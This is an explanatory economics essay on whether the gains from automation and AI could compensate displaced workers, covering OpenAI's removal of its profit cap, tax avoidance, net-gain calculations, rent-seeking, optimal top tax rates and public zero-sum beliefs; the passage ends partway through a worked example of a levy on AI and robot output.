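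No country has yet run without human labour, so historical examples cannot show whether pessimists are right that governments would neglect people whose labour they no longer needed. In the next few years, governments will still need most people to work. Workers who lose their jobs in that time are more likely to lose out because the majority still has jobs, enjoys the cheaper goods and would rather not pay to compensate them.

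### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once made a voluntary promise to limit how much its investors could gain. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. When it set up a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

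Before OpenAI abandoned the cap, it had already changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. Fortune (2025) reported in May that OpenAI planned to remove the cap altogether. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that demand for AI tools had been much higher than expected and that the company needed a more ordinary structure to raise capital.

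OpenAI completed the change that October. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the new structure removed the cap and secured a $30 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank, which could have cut its investment to $20 billion without the change.

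OpenAI kept some restrictions. Its *Built to benefit everyone* stresses that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which has become a public benefit corporation with the same mission. The foundation also owns shares, so it gains when the company does. But it no longer receives everything above a fixed limit, a right that would have been worth most if the company became extraordinarily profitable.

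The case closely fits the commitment problem, although the cap was never a promise to displaced workers and one company's decision proves little about others. The cap cost investors little while large profits were unlikely. Once such profits seemed likely, it made raising money harder, and the people it was meant to benefit took no part in the negotiations and had no contract to enforce.

### How gains escape tax

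To compensate workers, a government has to collect some of the gains from automation, but much of that gain is hard to tax even when everyone obeys the law. When automation lowers prices, customers are better off but owe no income tax on what they save. When automation raises a company's value, most countries tax the shareholders only when they sell. An owner whose shares have risen by $100 million can borrow against them for living expenses and owe no tax on the increase. In the United States, heirs can later sell the shares without paying tax on any rise during the owner's lifetime.

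Companies can also move profits between countries. Suppose the widget maker without competitors saves $19 million a year in a country that taxes profits at 25%. The government would normally collect $4.75 million of that. But if the company transfers its patents and software to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax, and pays that subsidiary $15 million a year to use them, only $4 million of the extra profit remains at home, and the government collects $1 million.

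The government has also lost the taxes on a thousand workers' wages. If each worker earned $20,000 and paid 20% of it in income and payroll taxes, that was $4 million a year. The government would be $0.75 million better off after automation if there were no profit shifting, but with profit shifting it is $3 million worse off, before paying any compensation.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, though not all of them have put it into law. The minimum reduces the gain from profit shifting, but a large company in this position could still save ten percentage points. The country with the low tax rate can also collect the extra tax itself, which doesn't help workers elsewhere.

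Taxing the machines directly would avoid some of these problems, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if only one country did so, firms might automate abroad instead. Workers could then lose their jobs to a foreign factory that their government cannot tax. A tax on sales is harder to escape, because a company can move its patents and machines more easily than its customers. But displaced workers would also pay that tax on what they buy.

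## Whether automation has produced a net gain

Even if a government could tax every gain from automation, it could repay the losers in full only if total gains exceeded total losses. The difference between these totals, counting everyone affected, is net wealth creation. The employer's profit is usually the easiest gain to see, but it is a poor guide to the net gain.

### What an employer's profit leaves out

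Suppose a widget worker earns $20,000 a year, and a machine could make the same number of widgets in her place. If the price of widgets stays the same, customers neither gain nor lose, so the net gain depends on what the machine costs and what the worker does next.

| Yearly cost of the machine | What the worker does next | Employer's gain | Worker's loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Takes a job that pays $14,000 | $19,000 | $6,000 | $13,000 |
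| $15,000 | Takes a job that pays $14,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | −$1,000 |
| $1,000 | Never works again and places no value on free time | $19,000 | $20,000 | −$1,000 |

The employer profits in every case. It makes the same $19,000 whether the worker finds another job or never works again, because its accounts don't include what happens to her after she loses the job.

When a machine replaces a worker, the net gain is what her next job or free time is worth to her minus the cost of the machine, regardless of her old wage. If every displaced worker could immediately find another job at the same pay, any machine cheaper than the worker it replaced would create wealth, and profit would be a reliable guide to whether automation had produced a net gain.

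The table assumes that the worker adds $14,000 of value in her new job and does not take it from somebody else. It also assumes that the machine's price reflects the labour and materials that went into it. If the manufacturer charges $15,000 a year for a machine that costs $10,000 a year to supply, the other $5,000 is the manufacturer's gain, and the net loss of $1,000 becomes a net gain of $4,000.

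### Machines that barely beat the worker

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" for automation that is just good enough to replace workers but hardly raises productivity. A machine that costs $19,000 a year displaces a worker paid $20,000, just as a machine that costs $1,000 does, but it saves only $1,000 a year instead of $19,000.

So-so automation can still produce a net gain. Suppose it displaces 1,000 workers and saves their employers $1 million a year. The workers all find similar jobs, but the extra competition for those jobs lowers the pay of 100,000 people by $50 a year each. This shifts $5 million a year from workers to the firms that employ them. Employers gain $6 million in all, and fully compensating the workers would take five-sixths of it. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) similarly explains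 how large changes in wage inequality can accompany modest gains in productivity.

Self-checkout in supermarkets is a common example of so-so automation, though whether the label fits depends on the customers. Suppose a cashier earns $15 an hour and serves 30 customers an hour, which costs the shop 50 cents per customer. A self-checkout machine costs 20 cents per customer, including theft, so the shop saves 30 cents. The cashier's next job pays $10 an hour, so she loses about 17 cents for each customer she would have served.

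That leaves a net gain of 13 cents, but the customers now do the scanning. The shop saves the same 30 cents whether this takes them more time or less. If it takes each customer an extra minute, which they value at 20 cents, the result is a net loss of 7 cents. If shorter queues save each customer half a minute instead, the net gain is 23 cents.

### Automation aimed at jobs that pay rents

A worker who earns $20,000 but could earn only $14,000 elsewhere receives a rent of $6,000. Employers may pay rents to keep people working hard, or because of union bargaining, licensing rules or custom. Extra pay for dangerous work or scarce skills is not a rent in this sense.

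Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that employers tend to automate jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one pays $20,000 and the other $14,000, and a machine could do either for $15,000. Employers will automate only the better-paid job. The employer gains $5,000, and the worker, who moves to the $14,000 job, loses $6,000 (second row of the table).

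Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the economy does not necessarily benefit when overpaid jobs disappear, because high pay has already led employers to create too few of them. A firm hires people until the last one adds only as much as she costs, so a worker in the $20,000 job adds about $20,000 of output. When a machine pushes her into the other job, she adds only $14,000. The amount firms and customers would pay for the machine therefore overstates its value to society, because it excludes her loss.

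One objection is that the worker could offer to take a pay cut. At $14,500 she would cost less than the machine and earn more than in her next-best job, so she and her employer would both gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that the problem disappears if employers and workers can bargain efficiently. Their argument holds only if something keeps the wage up, such as a national union contract or an employer's fear that workers will put in less effort for lower pay.

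They tested the theory on 500 groups of American workers, using data from 1980 to 2016. If automation destroys rents, it should have little effect on the wages of the worst-paid members of a group, who have no rents to lose. The best-paid may also avoid losses if machines cannot do their jobs. Wages followed this pattern, with the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group. Groups more exposed to automation also moved out of the kinds of jobs that people seldom quit, which suggests that those jobs had paid more than the alternatives. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' next-best option.

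The example of one worker shows roughly how this affects productivity, meaning output relative to all the labour and machinery that went into it. If her next-best job pays $14,000, a job with a 35% rent pays $18,900. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30%, so the machine costs $13,230. The employer gains $5,670 and the worker loses $4,900, which cancels 86% of the gain. The table repeats this calculation for other rents and compares the results with Acemoglu and Restrepo's full estimates for the American economy.

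| Pay above the next-best job | Employer's gain | Worker's loss | Net gain | Estimated effect of automation on US productivity, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5,040 | $2,800 | $2,240 | About +1.3% |
| 35% | $5,670 | $4,900 | $770 | +0.3% |
| 50% | $6,300 | $7,000 | −$700 | About −0.5% |

Without the loss of rents, automation would have raised productivity by 3% and the average real wage by about 4.5% instead of 0.5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation lowered real wages by 8% for men without a college degree.

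The net gain depends heavily on the assumed saving and rent. The 30% saving comes from research on industrial robots and was applied to every industry for lack of better data. In the one-worker example with a 35% rent, a 40% saving would more than triple the net gain, to $2,660. The rent is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 11% to 59%. With the original 30% saving, the net gain in the example disappears when the rent reaches 43%.

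The model also leaves out people who never work again, since everyone in it who loses a job finds another. American productivity still rose by about 30% over the period. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, nearly all of that growth came from technologies other than automation, such as new products and better tools for workers. Their result is therefore a criticism of automation in particular and is compatible with large gains from technology as a whole.

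### A change that passes the test in both directions

These examples measure each person's gain or loss as a single sum of money. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that when a change gives people more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test.

*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. In it, two people, here called Adam and Eve, would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

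| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adam has | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Eve has | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

Eve gains from the change and Adam loses. She could give him one unit of cotton, which would leave her with one unit, as before. He would have one unit of each good, which he prefers to the two units of wheat he started with. The change therefore passes the test.

Suppose the change has happened without compensation, and somebody proposes to undo it. That proposal passes the test too. Adam would get his two units of wheat back and could give one to Eve. He would then have one unit of wheat, as he did after the change, and she would have one unit of each good, which she prefers to two units of cotton.

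The contradiction arises because the test assumes that goods can be redistributed in the proposed situation but not in the current one. Scitovsky's remedy, as Feldman describes it, is to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted a stricter standard, requiring the new situation to be better for every possible division of income.

Just and colleagues think reversals are rare in practice. They argue that a new technology cannot cause one if it lets the economy produce at least as much of everything as before. This argument doesn't cover Coleman's example, where the change adds cotton but removes wheat. Just and colleagues had also argued that, with unchanged technology, a reversal requires a good that people buy less of as they get richer. They withdrew this claim in *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*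 (2013), but added that for a reversal the two people would need nearly opposite tastes, with one person's luxury being the other's necessity.

Most automation expands what an economy can produce, since people can still use the old methods. That ensures a net gain only if the economy makes the best use of the new technology, which it often does not do if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right about rents.

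### Gains that add up but cannot repay anyone

Analysts usually estimate each person's gain or loss in money and add up the results, rather than working out whether the winners could compensate the losers. In 1974 Robin Boadway found that the total can be positive even when such compensation is impossible.

Suppose there are 100 units of wheat and 100 of cotton. Adam always spends three-quarters of his income on wheat, and Eve always spends a quarter of hers. At first, each has $100 and both goods cost $1 a unit. A new law then transfers property from Eve to Adam. Because Adam spends a larger share of his income on wheat than Eve does, the price of wheat doubles to $2, while cotton still costs $1. Adam now has $250 and Eve has $50.

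1. At the new prices, Adam would need about $168 to be as well off as before. He has $250, so he has gained $82.
2. Eve would need about $119 to be as well off as before. She has $50, so she has lost $69.
3. The gains exceed the losses by $13.

Yet the law has not produced any extra wheat or cotton. The original division was already efficient, so neither person could have gained without the other losing. Adam therefore cannot restore Eve to her old position and keep any of his gain.

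The $13 gain appears because each calculation assumes that the person can switch from expensive wheat to cheap cotton. If both people switched, they would need 131 units of cotton, but there are only 100. Repealing the law would also seem to produce a gain, of about $9.

*The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (2021) shows that the paradox goes away when analysts use the prices that would exist if everyone were compensated. In this example, those are the original prices, and the total is zero. But analysts normally observe only the prices that exist without compensation.

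Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, find that a positive sum of these variations is necessary but not sufficient for the winners to be able to repay the losers, at least when a government can redistribute money without distorting people's choices. A negative sum therefore means that those who gain from a machine cannot fully repay those who lose, but a small positive sum doesn't show that they can, because it may come entirely from changes in prices.

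Feldman notes that adding up gains is reliable when relative prices stay the same. Most prices hardly change when one factory in a small trade automates, so the total is still fairly reliable. Automation across a whole economy would change the prices of many goods and make the total less reliable.

### What customers gain

The calculations for the widget worker held output and prices fixed, which leaves out much of what optimists value in automation. Suppose a thousand workers each make 1,000 widgets a year, and the only cost is their wages of $20,000 each. Replacing each worker with a machine that costs $15,000 a year reduces the cost of a widget from $20 to $15, and competition lowers the price by the same amount. Buyers of the original million widgets save $5 million, and the workers lose $6 million. If nothing else changes, the net loss is $1 million.

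But a lower price attracts new buyers. If sales rise to 1.6 million, the people who buy the extra 600,000 widgets value them at between $15 and $20. If they gain $2.50 on each, their total gain is $1.5 million, which turns the net loss into a net gain of $500,000.

Customers often receive most of the benefit from an invention. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept about 3% of the total value of major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. But the estimate covers technology in general and does not measure how much displaced workers lost.

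Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, misses much of what customers gain because it counts goods at their price, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore asked a sample of American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

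In March 2026, the average user of generative AI tools would have needed $124.50 to give them up for a month. Across 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Worldwide consumer revenue from such tools was only about $14 billion in 2025. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the annual value to users had reached $183 billion by July 2026 because more people were using the tools, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

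If each displaced worker lost $15,000 a year, it would take more than 11 million job losses to cancel out a $172 billion benefit. This supports the optimists, but the benefit is uncertain. The typical user wanted only about $11 a month to give up the tools, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. A minority of users account for most of the value. The answers were also hypothetical, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the total may be too low, since 12% of people refused even $500.

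Nearly half of the users had AI tools at work, so some of the value that users report may come from keeping up with competitors. A freelance translator might demand $300 to give up the tools for a month because her rivals would keep theirs and take her clients. If they all gave up the tools together, each might accept much less.

GDP can also overstate the benefits of automation, because it counts the production of the machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised American GDP by 14.4% between 1980 and 2016 but raised consumption by less than half a percent, because most of the extra output went into equipment.

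### AI in the productivity figures

The AI boom has had a similar effect on GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate GDP without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, building and equipping the centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect was small because Americans import most of the equipment. The rise in share prices brought the boom's total effect to about 0.6%.

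These are effects of spending. They would look much the same if the data centres turned out to be useless, so they are little evidence of whether AI creates wealth. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, left productivity gains out of the calculation. He believes these gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI. But they expect AI to have large and lasting effects, because adoption is growing quickly and the technology is still improving.

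Optimists explain the delay with the "J-curve", in which a new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it. If a firm with 100 employees hires five more to work out how to use AI, and its output stays the same for a year, its output per employee falls by nearly 5%. The benefit comes later, once the firm has reorganised its work. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that some costs are already visible, because demand from AI companies has raised the price of computer parts.

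Some optimists think the upward part of the curve has started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". Furman gave a Chinese business newspaper a more moderate forecast in July 2026. He estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, and he expected yearly growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). After ten years, output per hour would be about 10% higher than without this faster growth.

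Furman thought that perhaps a tenth of firms had already learned to use AI well and become much more productive. Most others had hardly tried, so he saw plenty of room for growth even if the models never improved. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov disagreed about the recent figures. He calculated that growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from better use of labour and equipment, and that by 2026 the same workers with the same equipment were producing less.

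Mihov's figures are consistent with the J-curve, but also with the view that AI is not yet worth its cost. Furman puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that this kind of spending could become the largest misallocation of capital in history if productivity does not rise enough. The equivalent in the widget example would be a machine that costs more than the worker's time is worth.

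Past pessimism about computers is a reason to be cautious about doubting the gains from automation. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Information technology was already driving a productivity boom in America, and later studies found that households gained a lot from e-commerce and fast internet access.

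Workers could also benefit from such a boom even if their share of income fell, a possibility that *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) discusses. If national income doubled while workers' share fell from 60% to 50%, total wages would still rise by two-thirds.

Higher productivity would not show whether there was a net gain, however, because output per worker leaves out people who have stopped working. Suppose 100 people each produce $50,000 a year, and machines that each cost $1,000 a year replace ten of them. If the ten never work again, output per remaining worker rises by about 11%, even after paying for the machines. Yet the 100 people together have $10,000 a year less than before, which is a net loss unless the ten's free time is worth at least that much to them.

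## Telling wealth creation from extraction

A country can gain from automation overall while some winners gain only at other people's expense. One firm might double its profit by halving its costs, and another by persuading a regulator to shut down its rivals. Their accounts could look similar, but only the cheaper production creates a surplus that could compensate the people who lost.

### Rent, profit and luck

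A singer who earns $5 million a year, but would still sing for $100,000, receives a rent of $4.9 million. Her fans pay willingly and enjoy the concerts, so her rent need not harm anyone. Assets can earn rents in the same way. A burglar's income is extraction, because he adds nothing to output. Rent-seeking means spending money or effort to win or protect a rent instead of producing something. A company that lobbies for a tariff on its competitors' goods is rent-seeking.

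A firm's profit is its revenue minus its costs, and it can come from creation or extraction. Luck explains why one person gained rather than another, but not whether anyone else lost as a result. A farmer who finds oil under her field and a clerk who wins a promotion because his rival fell ill are both lucky, but the farmer adds to the supply of oil, while the clerk gets a pay rise that would otherwise have gone to his rival.

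One way to separate creation from extraction is to compare the winner's gain, *g*, with the total gain to everyone including the winner, *T*. If *T* is at least as large as *g*, other people have not lost on balance. If *T* is zero or less, the whole gain came from other people. If *T* is between zero and *g*, the share of the gain that came from other people is (*g* − *T*)/*g*. When a machine saves an employer $19,000 and costs the worker a $6,000 rent, *T* is $13,000, and a little under a third of the employer's gain came from the worker.

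Many people would not count that third as extraction, because the worker had no right to keep the job. The calculation shows who paid for a gain, but not whether the winner was entitled to it. A shopkeeper can lose $6,000 to a burglar or to a cheaper shop across the road, but only the burglar has taken something the shopkeeper owned.

### The cost of competing for rents

Economists once thought theft and tariffs did little harm to society overall, since what one person loses another gains. In 1967 the American economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that burglars spend time and money on their trade, and householders spend money on locks. None of this spending produces anything people would want if there were no burglars.

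Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in a 1974 article about countries where firms needed government licences to import goods. She estimated that rents from government controls were about 7% of national income in India, and that rents from import licences alone were about 15% in Turkey. Rents that large gave firms good reason to spend heavily on winning them.

Suppose a licence is worth $1 million and ten firms compete for it. In a model that Tullock published later, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on lobbying. Each firm does best to spend $90,000 if the others do the same, so together they spend $900,000 and are only $100,000 better off. If the licence is valuable because it lets the holder charge more, customers have lost at least $1 million. The firms as a group cannot repay customers from the gain, because they have spent most of it competing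 for the licence.

William Baumol argued in 1990 that every society has enterprising people, and that a society's rules determine whether they get rich productively. In imperial China, the surest route to wealth was to pass the examinations for government office and then profit from the post. Baumol also retold a Roman story about a man who showed the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass. When the man said nobody else knew the secret, Tiberius had him beheaded so that gold would not lose its value. These are anecdotes, but they fit Krueger's evidence that people put effort into whatever pays.

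### Four hard cases

Suppose a pill costs $1 to make and sells for $10 because a patent keeps rivals out. Arbital's *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment*, an unfinished draft from 2017, calls intellectual property protection "technically rent". That description is accurate once the drug exists, since the company would keep making it for anything above $1. But the company might never have paid for the research without the prospect of the other $9.

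How much wealth the patent holder created depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the drug is worth $300 million a year to patients, costs almost nothing to make, and earns the company $200 million a year for the 20 years of the patent. If nobody else would have found the drug, patients gain too, and the company takes nothing from anyone. If a rival would have patented the same drug a year later, the company has added only one extra year of use, worth $300 million. Nearly all of the $4 billion it earns over the patent's life would otherwise have gone to the rival.

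A trader who profits by being a millisecond faster than others seems to extract wealth rather than create it. If news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.05, he can buy 100,000 shares at the old price before slower sellers react, making $5,000 at their expense. Without him, the price would have adjusted a moment later, and no business would have invested any differently.

Trading firms pay a great deal for this speed advantage. Spread Networks spent around $300 million on a cable between Chicago and the New York area, which opened in 2010 and shortened the round trip by about three milliseconds. The same speed also lets traders buy and sell at prices closer together, which saves ordinary investors money. A regulator who sees only a firm's yearly profit cannot tell how much came from offering these better prices and how much from exploiting slower traders.

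Price cuts are just as ambiguous. Suppose every existing widget maker has costs of $10 a widget and charges $10. A newcomer charges $8 until its rivals close and then raises the price. The table shows how the outcome depends on the newcomer's costs and its later price, assuming customers buy the same number of widgets throughout.

| Newcomer's cost | Later price | Newcomer's later gain per widget | Customers' gain or loss compared with $10 | Total gain |
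|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $14 | $4 | −$4 | $0 |
| $6 | $9.50 | $3.50 | +$0.50 | $4 |
| $6 | $14 | $8 | −$4 | $4 |

In the last row, half of the newcomer's gain comes from cheaper production and half from its customers. While the price is still $8, all three firms look equally generous. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know their costs, which firms usually keep secret, and their future prices.

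It is hard to say who created the value that comes from an AI model trained on other people's writing. Suppose a model learns from the work of 10 million writers and earns its owner $1 billion a year after costs. Without their writing there would be no model, so the writers might claim the whole billion. But leaving out any one of them would hardly change the model, so the owner might reply that each contributed almost nothing. Even if the owner split the full amount equally among them, each would receive $100 a year.

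Some writers also lose income because of the model. A cookery writer who loses readers because the model explains cooking better is in much the same position as the widget worker, but if the model reproduces her recipes, its owner is selling her work. In 2025 an American judge ruled that the AI company Anthropic could legally train models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, not the work that authors might lose to its models.

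### Compensation or restitution

Compensation comes out of a surplus if the winner created the gain, but it is restitution, the return of what was taken, if the winner extracted it. A newcomer with costs of $10 would have had no reason to drive out its rivals if it had been required to return everything it took from its customers. Extraction therefore raises the question of whether to allow the change at all.

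Owners have an incentive to say that they created their gains, and displaced workers have an incentive to say that the owners took them, but either claim can backfire. An owner who claims to have created $19 million a year in new wealth will struggle to argue that there is nothing to share. A worker who proves that a machine created no wealth also proves that there is no surplus to pay her from, and the obvious remedy is then to remove the machine. If she would rather have money than her old job, she may do better to agree that the machine created wealth.

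Owners may also refuse to pay because they fear a payment would look like an admission of guilt. Legal settlements often state that the payer admits no wrongdoing. Compensation agreements for automation could do the same, although some workers may want the admission as much as the money.

Extraction can also reduce the value of compensation after workers receive it. Arbital warns that when people's incomes rise, those who collect rents from them can sometimes raise their charges by the same amount. If a town has a fixed number of flats and every tenant receives an extra $1,000 a year, landlords may end up with most of it. This is a stronger objection to a basic income than to compensation, which replaces lost income. Compensation would stop housing costs from falling after mass layoffs, but should not push them above their earlier level.

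### A top tax rate of 57% or 83%

How heavily a government should tax top earners depends heavily on how much of their income comes from extraction. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2014) presents a formula for the best tax rate on the highest incomes. The best rate is defined as the one that most benefits everyone below the top bracket, with no weight given to extra money for the people in it.

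When the top rate falls, top earners report more income. They may be working harder, or they may be bargaining harder for a larger share of what their firm already earns, for example by pressing the board for a bigger bonus. The formula, leaving out tax avoidance, is

*τ* = (1 + *ab*) / (1 + *ae*)

- *τ* is the best top tax rate.
- *a* describes how far top incomes extend above the threshold for the top bracket. It equals the average income in the bracket divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. If the bracket starts at $500,000 and the average income in it is $1.5 million, *a* is 1.5.
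- *e* is the percentage by which top earners' reported income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The example uses 0.5.
- *b* is the part of *e* that comes from bargaining.

If the whole response is real work, *b* is zero and the best rate is 1/1.75, or 57%. If 0.2 of the response is real work and 0.3 is bargaining, the best rate is 1.45/1.75, or 83%. Piketty and colleagues give these same rates.

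The table shows where the difference comes from. It gives the effect per top earner of raising the top rate by one percentage point, with average income held at $1.5 million.

| | From 57%, all real work | From 57%, mostly bargaining | From 83%, mostly bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tax on the $1 million above the threshold | +$10,000 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Tax lost because top earners report less income | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$36,250 |
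| Income that goes to other people instead | $0 | +$10,500 | +$26,250 |
| Net gain to everybody else | $0 | +$10,500 | $0 |

At a top tax rate of 57%, each top earner responds to the tax increase by reporting $17,500 less income. If they report less because they work less, that income is never produced. If 60% of it is income they would have gained by bargaining, that $10,500 stays with shareholders and colleagues, so raising the rate further is worthwhile.

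Piketty and colleagues found that cuts in top tax rates went together with a larger share of income for the top 1%, but not with faster economic growth. They also found that American chief executives were paid more for good luck when top tax rates were low. Both findings suggest that top earners responded to lower tax rates by bargaining for more pay, since harder work ought to have raised output.

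The evidence on growth is weaker than it looks. If the top 1% earn a tenth of national income and a tax cut leads them to produce 10% more, total output rises by 1%. Spread over a decade, that increase would be hard to detect among everything else that affects growth. Countries that cut top tax rates may also have changed in other ways that raised top pay. The size of *b* therefore remains uncertain, and so does the choice between 57% and 83%.

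### Taxing people who do both

Lawyers enforce useful contracts and also fight over existing money, but tax officials see only a lawyer's total income. In *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, Rothschild and Scheuer (2015) ask how an income tax should discourage rent-seeking when nobody can separate it from productive work. They define rent-seeking as activity that earns the person doing it more than it adds to society's income.

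Suppose 10% of all income comes from rent-seeking that adds nothing. The government would tax that income at 100% if it could tax it separately, but it can only tax all income alike. Rothschild and Scheuer show that the best rate is then usually different from rent-seeking's 10% share of income, because the tax changes how much other people gain from rent-seeking.

1. Rent-seekers compete for a fixed sum, as fast traders do for the profits from outdated prices.
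2. The tax leads everyone to work less, so there is less competition for that sum.
3. Each hour of rent-seeking now pays better than before, compared with productive work.
4. Some people switch from productive work to rent-seeking, which undoes part of the benefit.

If rent-seekers take from each other, and people switch between rent-seeking and productive work moderately easily, the best corrective tax in this example is only about 5%. If rent-seekers take from productive workers instead, discouraging them makes productive work pay better and draws people towards it, so the same formula gives about 11%. To set the tax, a government would therefore have to know whom rent-seekers take from, as well as how much.

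Piketty and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that bargaining reduces everyone else's income by the same amount however hard they work, so nobody has a reason to switch. In an earlier version of the other model, by Rothschild and Scheuer (2011), the best top tax rates can be modest even if every high earner is an unproductive rent-seeker. This is because high earners who face a low tax compete harder for the available rents and leave less for anyone who might join them.

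Rothschild and Scheuer advise caution about using the income tax to discourage rent-seeking. Their advice applies less to a tax meant to fund compensation for displaced workers, because a government can have reason to tax the rich for that purpose without knowing how they earned their money.

### Public beliefs about profit

Voters decide on such taxes without knowing how much of a firm's profit comes from extraction, and many seem to assume that most of it does. Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017), in *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, conclude that people easily see how pursuing profit can lead firms to harm others but overlook how it can lead firms to benefit them.

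Bet On It's *The Psychology of People Against Profit* describes an early working paper by the same three researchers. Participants guessed the profits of 40 large American firms and rated each firm's value to society. Firms that participants thought were more profitable tended to get lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.62 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), though 30% of participants tended to rate profitable firms as more valuable. In a separate test, participants read about imaginary organisations, such as one that collected blood plasma and sold it to hospitals. They rated the same organisation as less valuable when the description called it a for-profit corporation instead of a nonprofit.

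That test is good evidence of a bias against profit, because only the label changed. It is harder to show that the participants were wrong about real firms. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, more profitable companies tend to contribute more to society, for example through environmental responsibility and philanthropy. But this doesn't show that their profits came from creating wealth, since a monopoly could fund the same contributions by overcharging its customers.

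In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023 to measure a broader belief, that one group's gains usually come at the expense of others. They asked respondents whether they agreed that when one income class becomes wealthier, it is usually at the expense of other groups. The most common response was "agree". Respondents agreed less with similar statements about trade, ethnic groups and non-citizens.

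People with more zero-sum views favoured redistribution more, even if they were rich. Chinoy and colleagues measured support on a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusted for party, education and other differences. The most zero-sum people scored higher than the least zero-sum by about 0.13 among those with household incomes under $25,000, and by 0.20 among those with over $100,000. Part of this gap is almost automatic, since someone who thinks the rich took their money from others will probably want them to return it. When the researchers left the statement about income classes out of their measure of zero-sum views, the gaps shrank to 0.04 and 0.12.

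Zero-sum thinking may help displaced workers, because people who think this way are more likely to believe that the winners owe something. But it may also lead voters to prefer stopping a change to sharing its gains. Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum thinkers were also more likely to want restrictions on immigration. The researchers did not ask about machines, but voters might reason about machines in a similar way.

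Zero-sum beliefs depend partly on people's experience of the economy. Americans whose families had risen in the income ranking held weaker zero-sum beliefs, as did people in surveys from 72 countries who grew up during faster growth. *Economic Inequality Fosters the Belief That Success Is Zero-Sum* (Davidai, 2023) found in ten studies that people who perceive more inequality are more inclined to see success as zero-sum. If automation makes owners much richer than everyone else, more people may conclude that the owners took the money from others, even if the machines created all of it.

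### A ledger for machine-made income

Better accounting might settle some of these disputes. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose that every AI agent or robot above a certain size should have a registered owner and a record of its work. A ledger would record how much of the value a firm adds comes from human labour, AI, robots, data and other capital. The owner would pay a levy on the part that AI and robots produced.

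Their example is a delivery firm that replaces 70 of its 100 workers and adds $1 million of value in a month.

1. The ledger attributes 30% of the value to people, 25% to AI, 30% to robots, 5% to data and 10% to other capital.
2. AI and robots together account for $550,000. After the firm deducts $50,000 for electricity, computing and maintenance, $500,000 is subject to the levy.
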